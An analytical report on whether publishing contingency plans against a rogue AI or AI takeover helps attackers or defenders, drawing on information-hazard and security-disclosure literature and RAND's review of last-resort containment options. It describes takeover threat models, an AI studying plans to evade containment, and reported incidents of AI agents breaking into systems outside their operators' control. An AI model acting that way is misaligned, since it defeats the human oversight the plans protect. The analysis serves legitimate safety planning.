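# Can plans for stopping an AI takeover help attackers? Secrecy and preparedness in contingency planning

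## What a plan against an AI takeover contains and how an attacker could use it

A contingency plan against an AI takeover sets out how people would stop AI systems that had escaped human control and then restore essential services. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will, and a rogue AI is a system acting outside human control and against human interests. Suppose a government asks an engineer how to cut power to a rogue AI whose data centres are at the edge of a city. She has to find out which parts of the grid feed those buildings, who can switch them off, and what else would lose power. An attacker could use the same information to cut power to the city.

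Much of what a plan against an AI takeover contains could help attackers as well as defenders. Instructions for isolating a network or restarting a power grid show what a society depends on and where it is vulnerable, and a terrorist, a hostile state or the AI itself could use them to plan an attack. But keeping the plan secret makes it harder to prepare, because the people who would have to carry it out cannot practise a plan they have never seen.

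### Loss of control, containment and restoration

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), sets a lower threshold, applying the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The difference matters to a planner because the lower threshold includes incidents that a company could end in an afternoon, which would not justify blacking out a city. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes passively ceding control to AI systems from having systems actively undermine it, and adds that people might release highly autonomous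 systems on purpose.

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading or acting. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases it on the infrastructure an advanced AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He ranks the measures by how much they disrupt. The mildest stay within a single facility. Stronger measures include shutting down regions of cloud computing and cutting network connections. The most disruptive is the emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

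*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (Eurasia Review, 2026) describes a real but mild incident. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had internet access by design. The incident is evidence that containment can work when the operator is watching and can reach the machines, but we can learn little from it about containing an AI spread across other people's computers.

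Restoration means bringing infrastructure back into service after an attack, a failure or a deliberate shutdown. Gruetzemacher says responders have to eliminate the threat before they relax containment, because switching everything back on with the AI still present would return them to where they started. The shutdown also does damage, and he expects that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause tremendous shocks to supply chains. A usable plan therefore covers how to stop services, how to bring them back, and in what order.

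### Why people are writing such plans now

Planning can be justified without proof that a takeover is close. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". That label is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployment, and the systems assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still reported no immediate risk of loss of control from existing systems, but said policymakers have to prepare for a danger whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain.

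Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported in *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell counted the episode among "significant loss of control events".

Governments had already begun to prepare for AI emergencies. A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a broad consensus forming in China that the country should prepare for AI emergencies. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices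 for organisations whose AI systems might behave dangerously, according to the Russian-language report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) ("The US has drawn up a protocol in case AI agents get out of control"). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on the AI industry's preparations for a worst case, and *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms reportedly drawing up contingency plans.

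An attacker could learn much more from some of these documents than from others. The American guidance, by that account, gathers existing security practices into a checklist and proposes no fundamentally new defences. A grid operator's switching instructions for a particular region would reveal far more.

### Four things a plan can give away

Attack knowledge is information that makes a harmful attack easier to think of, target or carry out. Its uplift is how much it adds to what the attacker could already find or work out. A plan can contain attack knowledge in four forms, which need different precautions.

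The simplest thing an attacker could learn from a plan is that a certain kind of harm is possible or worth attempting. Such an idea needs no technical detail, and nobody can take it back once it is public. But many of the ideas in a plan against a takeover are obvious. Anyone can think of cutting the power, so an attacker learns very little from a document that mentions it.

A containment plan needs methods, which are instructions for carrying it out. Operators have access that an intruder may lack, so a procedure that begins with an authorised engineer at a control desk may be of little use to someone who cannot get into the building. A method that works without that access would help an attacker much more.

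A list of critical points identifies the few parts of a system whose loss would bring down the rest. Planners need this list to decide where to cut and what to protect and repair first. An attacker can use the same ranking of urgent repairs to choose targets. Unlike the operator's procedure, the list is just as useful to an outsider.

The remaining form is a mechanism that an attacker can seize, such as a remote switch for shutting down data centres. Building the mechanism creates the danger, even if nobody publishes anything about it. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers, automatic mechanisms that disconnect AI systems when something goes wrong, to default to disconnection if someone compromises them. That default is sensible against a rogue AI, but it lets a saboteur who wants an outage cause one by compromising the circuit-breakers.

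Mechanisms can be legal as well as physical. Many US state laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, and they often define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" threat to life or property. The Cato Institute (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, therefore wants legislators to set the trigger, scope and duration of such powers before an AI emergency. It cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days, but only after the governor had used the powers.

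### Information hazards

The usual terms for the first three forms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside false information, though it can also do harm.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. In a plan against an AI takeover, detailed methods and lists of critical points are data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which a capable reader may be able to supply. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

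Attention hazards deserve particular care in infrastructure planning, where each fact may be harmless and easy to find by itself. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to consider, and most would fail. Bostrom points out that defenders who concentrate on their worst weaknesses do part of the attacker's searching. The fact that information was already public is therefore only a partial justification for a report that gathers it from scattered sources and ranks it.

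Bostrom also warns against clumsy attempts to suppress information. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable, and censorship can enlarge its audience. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. These warnings don't settle whether to publish a given plan. Bostrom expressly leaves open how common and serious the harms of information are and how they compare with its benefits. Other writers have proposed formal tests for that comparison.

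### Who might misuse a plan

Criminals and terrorists gain most from a document that identifies promising targets for them, because they tend to have few specialists and little time. Such a document could change what they attempt. But a plan that names a weakness may not help a small group much if acting on it requires official access, rare equipment or a large staff.

A hostile state has its own engineers and intelligence services. It already knows that a grid matters and may have mapped much of the network. It could still benefit from current details, or from control of a mechanism that it can hold in reserve until a crisis. Bostrom calls this enemy hazard and observes that defenders often create it themselves, because military research produces information that spies then steal.

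A rogue AI would read the plan to learn what people intend to do to it. It could then prepare for the measures they name and look for the ones they have overlooked. An AI system might already have seen a published plan in its training data. But Gruetzemacher argues that a resilient society with credible means of containment makes a takeover harder for an AI system to plan and may deter it from trying. He attributes this effect to the preparations themselves and does not argue for publishing plans, although an AI can be deterred only by measures it knows or suspects to exist.

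The deterrence argument is speculative. It assumes an AI that weighs its chances and holds back when they look poor, and Gruetzemacher limits it to AI systems that deliberately work against people, since threats cannot deter accidents. He also concedes that leaders may be unlikely to order a shutdown with catastrophic side effects unless society can withstand it. An AI that read such a plan might conclude that nobody would carry it out. Deterrence also does not require full disclosure. Bostrom suggests that the Cold War superpowers may have kept some ambiguity in their strategic postures because uncertainty made their threats more effective. A government could likewise announce that it can contain a rogue AI but keep the details secret.

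### Why a grid is harder to protect than a cipher

Computer security has an old rule for systems whose design might leak. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". A design that meets this standard can be published, so outsiders can examine it and report its faults. If someone steals the key, the users can replace it and keep using the same system.

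A cable or substation has no such key. Its location is fixed, and its importance depends on how engineers built the network around it. Much of the equipment stands in plain view, so secrecy was never very strong, but it can be hard to learn which pieces matter most. If a list of the most critical sites leaks, the owner cannot quickly replace them. Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on a secret design still holds for a grid, but the remedy is spare equipment, alternative routes and physical protection, which are far more expensive than a new cipher key.

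Some parts of a plan against a takeover can still follow the principle. Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure, and that restarting large energy systems after a shutdown should require dual control with physical authentication. An operator could publish either rule, keep the credentials secret and change them if they were stolen. Redundancy helps in a different way, because a stolen list of sites is less useful when no single site is indispensable.

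### The danger of a plan that few people know

Secrecy makes a plan less effective, first of all by making it harder to rehearse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for regular drills, and for using the failures they reveal to correct both the plans and the systems for carrying them out. RAND, a US research institute that has also studied technical ways to stop a rogue AI, has run one kind of rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can show whether leaders understand their options, but not whether an order would reach the right control room or whether the equipment would respond to it.

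The Eurasia Review article gives a hypothetical example of a stop order that doesn't fully take effect. A military operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface confirms the order, but a subordinate software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The stop procedure is complete on paper, and someone would discover the fault only by testing the procedure under realistic conditions and checking the result against independent records.

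Restoring normal operation needs just as much practice, and the American guidance of October 2026 asks organisations to test their procedures for it in advance. It also asks them to report incidents early and to publish lessons that others could use. A flaw that one operator finds in a drill may exist at many others, and those operators cannot fix it if the finding is kept secret.

Carrying out a plan takes even more people. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, employees of an AI company see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to contact. Grid engineers, network operators, hospitals and food distributors would have to act during a large shutdown, and stopping an AI running in several countries would require help from foreign governments. Political leaders will not order these measures without some confidence that the country could survive them. Gruetzemacher notes that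 the public cannot tell whether existing US plans would withstand a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

These people do not all need the same information. A hospital needs to know how many days it may be without power so it can stock enough fuel and medicine, but it does not need to know which substations the planners intend to switch off.

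## How to judge whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Publishing part of a plan for stopping an AI takeover makes people safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Writers on computer security, terrorism, AI research and biology have all tried to explain what determines which side benefits more. None of them had AI takeovers in mind, so their tests need some adapting.

### Swire's model: secrecy works best against a first attack

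Peter Swire, an American legal scholar, began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Computer security experts, who follow Kerckhoffs's rule, say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies prefer the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's 2004 article, explains that he sorted cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. It can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cases. The last column of the table applies them to takeover plans, which Swire did not discuss.

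| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Part of a takeover plan that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A rule that two authorised people must approve a restart |
| Military | High | Low | The order in which a response team will cut an AI's connections |
| Information sharing | High | High | A list of the equipment that most needs spares |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The bare idea of cutting the power |

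In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) explained that computer security so often favours openness because it differs from most physical security in three ways: attacks are more numerous, attackers learn from each one, and they communicate with each other. A secret defence works best against the first attack, when the attacker does not know what to expect, and each further attempt makes the defence less surprising.

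Some invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of uncovering a secret, and attackers tell one another what they find. The secret has a 95% chance of surviving one attempt, but only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of surviving 50. Hackers can make 50 attempts on a firewall in an afternoon, or buy a copy of a popular program and experiment on it at home. An enemy facing hidden land mines risks heavy losses with each attempt. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that secrecy helps little when attackers can probe easily, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

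Surveillance is a special case because people who do not know they are being watched learn nothing from the experience. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, highlights Swire's remark that secrecy helps a watcher a great deal. By the same reasoning, the monitoring that detects a rogue AI should stay secret longer than the barriers that stop one, since an AI that runs into a barrier knows about it.

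Swire posted his draft to a mailing list for people who publish software flaws. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected its comparison between computers and physical objects, arguing that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone hacked them today. He urged Swire to consider not publishing the paper. Swire answered that copying does not change everything about security, and that some physical situations also involve repeated attacks, learning and communication.

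Swire made the stronger general argument, but Aitel's chair reveals the model's weakest assumption, that defenders can tell how much attackers have learned. An operator who has not noticed the first 99 intrusions will treat the hundredth as a first attack and trust a secret that is already worthless. She cannot use the model to discover her mistake, because it rates its variables only as high or low, without numbers.

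### Applying the model to a plan that people may use only once

A plan for stopping a rogue AI looks like a strong candidate for secrecy. The AI would face containment for the first time, and if it guessed wrongly about which measure would come first, it might lose its computers before it could correct the mistake. The timing and order of the response therefore belong in Swire's military case.

The equipment the plan relies on is much less of a surprise to attackers. Grids and networks run every day, and their ordinary failures show outsiders how they behave. An AI could probe a network for months before it did anything alarming, and many copies of it could pool what they learned. Human attackers can also watch and probe these systems and share what they learn. A planner should assume that attackers will eventually learn secrets about permanent equipment, even if nobody has carried out the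 plan.

Defenders also get only one attempt. A software company that survives an attack can study it and repair the fault, so its defences improve over time. A plan against a takeover hasn't been tested this way, and a fault in it may first appear on the day people need it. Drills can provide some of this experience, but they test the plan against what the organisers imagine an AI would do. Because the plan is used only once, its secrets are more valuable, but its mistakes are also harder to find.

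Swire also considered who has to act on the information. Disclosure tends to help attackers rather than defenders in a military setting, where commanders can verify who is on their side and order them to improve the defences. It helps defenders more when many third parties need the information, nobody can send it only to the friendly ones, and no hierarchy can order them to act. A plan for stopping an AI takeover involves both situations. A small team inside one power company can receive secret orders, but many outsiders must also act, and they have no common commander. The plan may therefore need a confidential annex and a public chapter.

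Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the mailing list, made a point that supports this division. He thought Swire had exaggerated the difference between soldiers and open-source programmers, because a free-software licence only requires programmers to share code with the people who receive the program, so even people who distrust secrecy allow disclosure to a limited audience.

### Terrorists and governments searching for the same weaknesses

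*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that terrorists might use, and distinguishes three kinds. Organisational information, such as captured documents that show how a group operates, is about the terrorists themselves. General information, such as data on a communications network, can reveal weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Target-specific information describes weaknesses that the government already knows about.

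They modelled the release of general information as a race. The government and the terrorists both search for weaknesses, the government to repair them and the terrorists to attack them, and the release speeds up both searches. The terrorists may find a better target if they keep looking, but searching uses up resources and gives the government time to repair the weaknesses they hope to exploit. At some point they stop and attack the best target they have found. If the government searches much faster than they do, a long search isn't worthwhile for them, and they hit valuable targets less often. Any release does harm if the terrorists search much faster than the government.

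One of their examples is a US border system that checked visitors' fingerprints. Outside researchers took performance data from a government website and found a way for terrorists to evade the system. They also found a remedy that would work even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated, and the programme was adopting a version of it. The managers had never thought of the weakness, so they could hardly have known which experts to send the data to privately.

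Releasing information about a specific target involves a different trade-off. It makes terrorists more likely to know about the site but can also make an attack there less likely to succeed. Shapiro and Siegel favour release when terrorists probably know already and openness would greatly improve protection. When both conditions are unlikely to hold, they want the government to keep the information secret. They could not see, for example, how it would help to publish which parts of government buildings are most vulnerable to a bomb.

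Private ownership strengthens the case for disclosure. A company that suffers an attack pays for its own repairs but rarely for all the harm to its neighbours, so it spends too little on protection. Shapiro and Siegel report that the US power industry became serious about stockpiling spare parts only after many articles had publicised the shortage. Telling the owner privately may not be enough. When the US nuclear regulator revised the threats that power plants had to be able to repel, it left out some weapons identified as a danger in intelligence assessments, because the industry said defending against them would cost too much.

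The argument's weakest assumption is that the government and its helpers can make better use of information than the attackers can. That was reasonable for small terrorist groups in 2010, when Shapiro and Siegel called the opposite case highly unlikely. But a hostile state has its own analysts, and a rogue AI capable of a takeover might search faster than all the defenders together. Under their model, the government should withhold general information from such an opponent. Shapiro and Siegel also assume that the government seeks only the public good, but of the 186 homeland security officials who answered their survey, 40% said they gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash from a release. An official is more likely to be blamed for an attack on a weakness she published than for a repair that nobody made because she kept quiet.

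*Protecting Sensitive Information* argues for more restraint. It objects to publishing risk assessments and imaginative attack scenarios in the open literature in the name of scientific openness or the public's right to know. It argues that people resist attempts to manage such material partly because they wrongly expect harsh legal restrictions on speech, when writers could simply exercise more discipline. Self-restraint is attractive to people who write plans for stopping an AI takeover because it needs no new law, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants to publish.

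### Why AI research and biology may differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. Some critics responded with two arguments from software security, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that researchers needed the model to prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments might not apply to AI, because they depend on how easily someone can fix a disclosed weakness.

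A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to millions of machines over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and he acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing them, which would have had to be done building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe put much AI misuse in this harder group, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone used it on the calls that matter, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

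Shevlane and Dafoe also examine who gains from a publication. Some attackers would have found the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession"), and others could not apply it. Publication most helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who can use an idea but not discover it. By that reasoning, a competent group of modest size may gain more from a takeover plan than either a hostile state or a petty criminal. The form of publication also changes which attackers fall in this zone. A ready-made tool helps the less skilled, while a new insight helps experts who would not have reached it themselves.

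Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the common defense for publishing that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. If every researcher relied on it, all of them could publish and none would feel responsible, so the two advise each researcher to choose the rule that the whole field ought to follow.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. This assumes that AI misuse mostly exploits things that are hard to repair, which the paper supports with examples but no measurements. The assumption fits fake voices better than it fits AI systems that find flaws in software, since companies can patch those flaws. Takeover plans resemble physical locks more than software, because they deal largely with buildings, cables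 and heavy equipment, which are hard to alter.

Biology gives defenders less time. Shevlane and Dafoe cite *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, for the points that using published research can take a large investment and complementary knowledge, and that publication is easier to justify when scientists can develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time. The second point rests on a weak assumption about timing, because a laboratory treatment protects nobody until factories have made it and doctors have given it to patients, and an attacker may need less time than that.

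The need for complementary knowledge offers real protection, because written instructions often leave out what practitioners know by habit. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start projects on long-term risks, gives an example in its reading guide on information hazards. In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy found that it could no longer make a material used in its nuclear warheads. Its documentation was insufficient and the people who had made the material had retired, so it spent nine years and 70 million dollars inventing a substitute. An attacker who obtains a plan for stopping a takeover might have the same difficulty, and so might the plan's owners if they keep it secret and never practise it.

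### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can combine these considerations. All the numbers below are illustrative and none is an estimate.

Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds while the information is secret. Disclosure adds u to that chance, and the repairs it prompts then remove a fraction f of the risk. Disclosure lowers the losses from attacks if

(s + u)(1 − f) < s.

If attackers' chance of success is s = 0.2 and disclosure adds u = 0.1, the chance rises to 0.3, and repairs must remove more than a third of that risk to bring it below 0.2. In general, repairs break even when they remove a fraction f = u/(s + u) of the risk. If attackers already know most of the information, u may be only 0.02, and the break-even fraction falls to one-eleventh. This is why Shapiro and Siegel are willing to publish what terrorists probably know.

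Now take a weakness that nobody can repair, so that f = 0. Disclosure can only make an ordinary attack more likely to succeed, and it needs some other benefit to justify it. For a takeover plan, that benefit is a better response to a takeover. Let r be the chance of an attack in a given year and L the loss from a successful one. Let q be the yearly chance of a takeover attempt, M the loss it would cause, and g the fraction of that loss which people would avoid because more of them knew the plan. Disclosure pays only if

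q · g · M > r · u · L.

If L = 1 and M = 100, a takeover causes 100 times the loss of one ordinary attack. With r = 0.02 and u = 0.1, disclosure adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002 to the expected loss from attacks each year. With q = 0.001, it reduces the expected loss from a takeover by 0.001 × 100 × g = 0.1g, where g is the fraction by which wider knowledge of the plan cuts the takeover loss. The two amounts are equal when g = 0.02, so disclosure is better than secrecy only if wider knowledge cuts the takeover loss by more than 2%.

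An AI takeover has never happened, so nobody can estimate a plan's effect on one accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%. The chance q is no easier to estimate. Someone who favors publication can also justify it by choosing a large enough M. If a takeover were ten thousand times worse than an attack, a g of 0.02% would be enough. But a large M equally magnifies the harm of getting the sign of g wrong. If the AI learns more from the plan than the defenders do, g is negative and disclosure raises the risk of both a takeover and an attack.

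The formula also assumes that publication leaves the number of attacks unchanged. If publication attracts attackers and raises r from 0.02 to 0.03, the expected attack loss rises from 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 to 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. That is an increase of 0.005, so g has to exceed 5% for disclosure to be worthwhile. Such an effect is quite possible. Nonlinear's guide mentions a form of product tampering that had long been feasible but started happening repeatedly after publicity.

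The formula leaves out other factors that could favor either secrecy or disclosure. Three favor secrecy. Better protection at one site may send attackers to another, as Shapiro and Siegel point out. Attackers can also act before repairs are finished, and a government can't undo publication, although it can always publish a secret later. One factor favors disclosure, which is that it lets citizens judge whether their government is prepared. The formula also treats disclosure as all or nothing, so a planner would do better to apply it separately to each part of the plan and each possible audience. Later sections present evidence on where attackers get their information and on the measured effects of disclosing software flaws, which could replace some of the guesses about u and f.

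### The dispute over discussing catastrophic risks openly

In an argument on an internet forum, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, proposed valuing a public statement by how much it improves humanity's chances through better preparation, minus how much it worsens them by informing bad actors. He expected the result to favour open discussion of possible catastrophes, as long as nobody published the technical details. He argued that people trying to prevent disasters need a full list of the dangers, while an attacker needs the technical knowledge for only one. He also thought public discussion could attract funding and let researchers compare risks that separate groups would otherwise study in secret. So much dangerous information was already available, in his view, that more discussion could hardly make things worse.

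Gregory Lewis, who co-wrote the biotechnology paper, replied that he did not think further disclosure would now do little harm. Many criminals and terrorists are unsophisticated, he argued, and may learn from a discussion an idea that experts consider obvious. He also doubted that leaving out the details makes an idea safe, because thinking of the harmful use may be harder than working out how to carry it out. He therefore thought that, by default, people should not publish novel and potentially dangerous ideas, and that they should judge novelty by what a poorly informed attacker knows. He wanted authors to first approach the people who could reduce the danger. In biology, he said, that group is usually small and known.

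Lewis is more persuasive about new ideas than about who should see a plan for stopping a takeover. A biologist with a worrying result can probably find the relevant laboratories and officials. But almost everyone would have to live through a long shutdown, and the planners don't know many of the people who could improve the preparations. Another contributor to Nonlinear's guide argues that nobody changes course without a clear and detailed explanation, and that the person keeping the secret cannot always know who needs one. Turchin's list of dangers suits this wider audience. A public warning that a shutdown could last several days adds little to what an attacker knows.

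Nonlinear's guide also describes a test that separates such cases by potency (how large an effect the information could have) and rarity (how few others have it or will soon work it out). Information of low potency needs no special care. If information is potent but common, it is too late for secrecy, and it is better to focus on preventing its use. Only information that is both potent and rare needs to be controlled. The idea of cutting power to data centres is potent and common, so it is better to protect the switches than to suppress the idea. A new ranking of a country's most critical equipment may be both potent and rare.

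Even a careful author can misjudge whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders, and one mistaken author is enough to make a secret public. If ten people independently discover something that should stay secret, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Brian Wang, who raised it in the forum discussion, concluded that an author's own analysis is never enough to justify publishing, and that the author should first ask several others privately whether they agree.

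## The published plans for stopping a rogue AI

Most published plans for stopping a rogue AI state only general principles. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, went into much more detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which RAND published in November 2025. He examined three drastic measures that the United States might take against an AI that had spread around the world. It could detonate nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable. The paper is a useful test of the arguments about disclosure because he publicly discusses weak points of the internet without considering how a human attacker might misuse the discussion.

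### The emergency Vermeer had in mind

Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and that the authorities consider it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the US could carry out quickly and alone. He therefore leaves out milder measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks both are probably critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism is about last-resort measures, so it doesn't show that people would fail to contain an AI that was still inside one company's buildings.

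Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026) that the three measures are among the responses experts suggest most often. Vermeer complained to him that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work, or whether they would create as many problems as they solved. His paper examines what would have to be true for each measure to succeed.

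### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. This effect has been public knowledge for decades. According to Vox, a US test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii.

Vermeer argues that a pulse would stop a rogue AI only if four conditions held:

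- The pulse damages the equipment the AI depends on. Buildings and surge protection weaken it, perhaps especially at large computing centres, and nobody can learn how much damage it would do without setting one off.
- The US has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them. A global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people, who would lose much of the power and communications they needed to keep fighting.
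- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate, although the detonations would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. A plan that depends on several conditions is fragile. As a made-up example, if each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). At 50% each, they would all hold about 6% of the time. If the authorities know which buildings the AI is using, Vermeer would rather they cut the power.

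This part of the paper is of almost no use to attackers. A terrorist group that wanted to cause such a pulse would need nuclear warheads and rockets, and reading about the effect wouldn't help it get them. A nuclear-armed state has its own specialists, and the US government has published studies of the danger.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three approaches. Two would disrupt shared systems that direct internet traffic, and the third would physically disconnect equipment.

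All three are difficult because engineers built the internet to survive the loss of its parts. To disrupt the shared systems everywhere, the US government would need to control many organisations at once, some of them abroad. Vermeer also has to assume that the AI could not work around the damage. He considers this particularly unrealistic, because some of what the shutdown would remove is there for human convenience, and a capable AI might manage without it. Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he believes nobody could disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter.

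A successful internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of other infrastructure. It would also leave the AI running on the computers it had already reached, and people would have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the search.

Vermeer mentions that restructuring the internet might make prompt physical disconnection feasible. That would make containment easier, but it would also create a shutdown mechanism that an attacker could seize. The internet is hard to switch off today partly because no such mechanism exists.

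### Using AI programs against a rogue AI

The remaining option is to release AI programs designed to work against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer credits this idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and delete it.

A hunter would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and obedient enough for people to trust, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter's makers would have to restrict it, which would put it at a disadvantage against an unrestricted opponent. But they could run it on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal. A kill switch built into the vermin would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find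 the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional.

He thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other measures, but calls them highly speculative. Nate Soares, a researcher who has argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, told Vox he was even more sceptical. Gruetzemacher, whose framework draws on the paper, gives the programs a smaller role. He would use them mainly to eliminate an AI that people had already contained, because they could not immediately cut off the infrastructure it needs.

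The paper lists the abilities such a program would need but gives no design, so a reader could not build one from it. A government that built one would have a tool for breaking into other people's computers on a massive scale, and would have to keep it from thieves as well as from the rogue AI.

### What planners gain from the paper

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not stop an AI that has spread globally, that planning and coordination before a crisis could reduce the risk, and that preventing such a crisis is all the more important because there may be no good response to it. The advice about coordination is the most practical. He had assumed that the US would act alone and at short notice, but if governments and companies agreed on their roles beforehand, they could use faster and less destructive local measures instead.

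These findings are valuable to governments because officials who believe they can always switch off the internet may take more risks earlier on. Knowing that this last resort would probably fail gives planners a reason to spend money on monitoring and on containment inside data centres.

Most of this benefit does not depend on the technical details. The paper's summary gives the conclusions and the general nature of each measure, and an official could act on them without knowing any site's name. The details matter more to network engineers who want to check Vermeer's reasoning, since they would notice if he had misjudged how easily traffic could be rerouted.

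RAND could have published the summary and offered the technical analysis to engineers who asked for it. The objection is that RAND doesn't know every engineer who might find a mistake, and Shapiro and Siegel's border example shows that this can matter. But this objection supports explaining the internet's general design more than it supports identifying particular places, because an engineer can judge whether redundancy would defeat a shutdown without a short list of the most important buildings.

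### What an attacker gains from it

Vermeer worked from open sources. His analysis of the internet draws on *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, which Benjamin Rothenberger and colleagues presented at a European security workshop in 2017, and on public directories, industry maps and other published studies. A hostile state's analysts would already know this material. In the terms of Nonlinear's guide, the information is potent but not rare, which limits how much an attacker could learn from the paper.

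Vermeer's paper still adds something, because he brought scattered sources together, compared several ways of disrupting the same system, and said which he thought more practical. Bostrom warned about this kind of work because it does part of an attacker's searching. Vermeer also named some of the places that carry the most traffic. Readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" probably gain the most, which here means a group that could damage a site but has nobody who understands how networks fit together.

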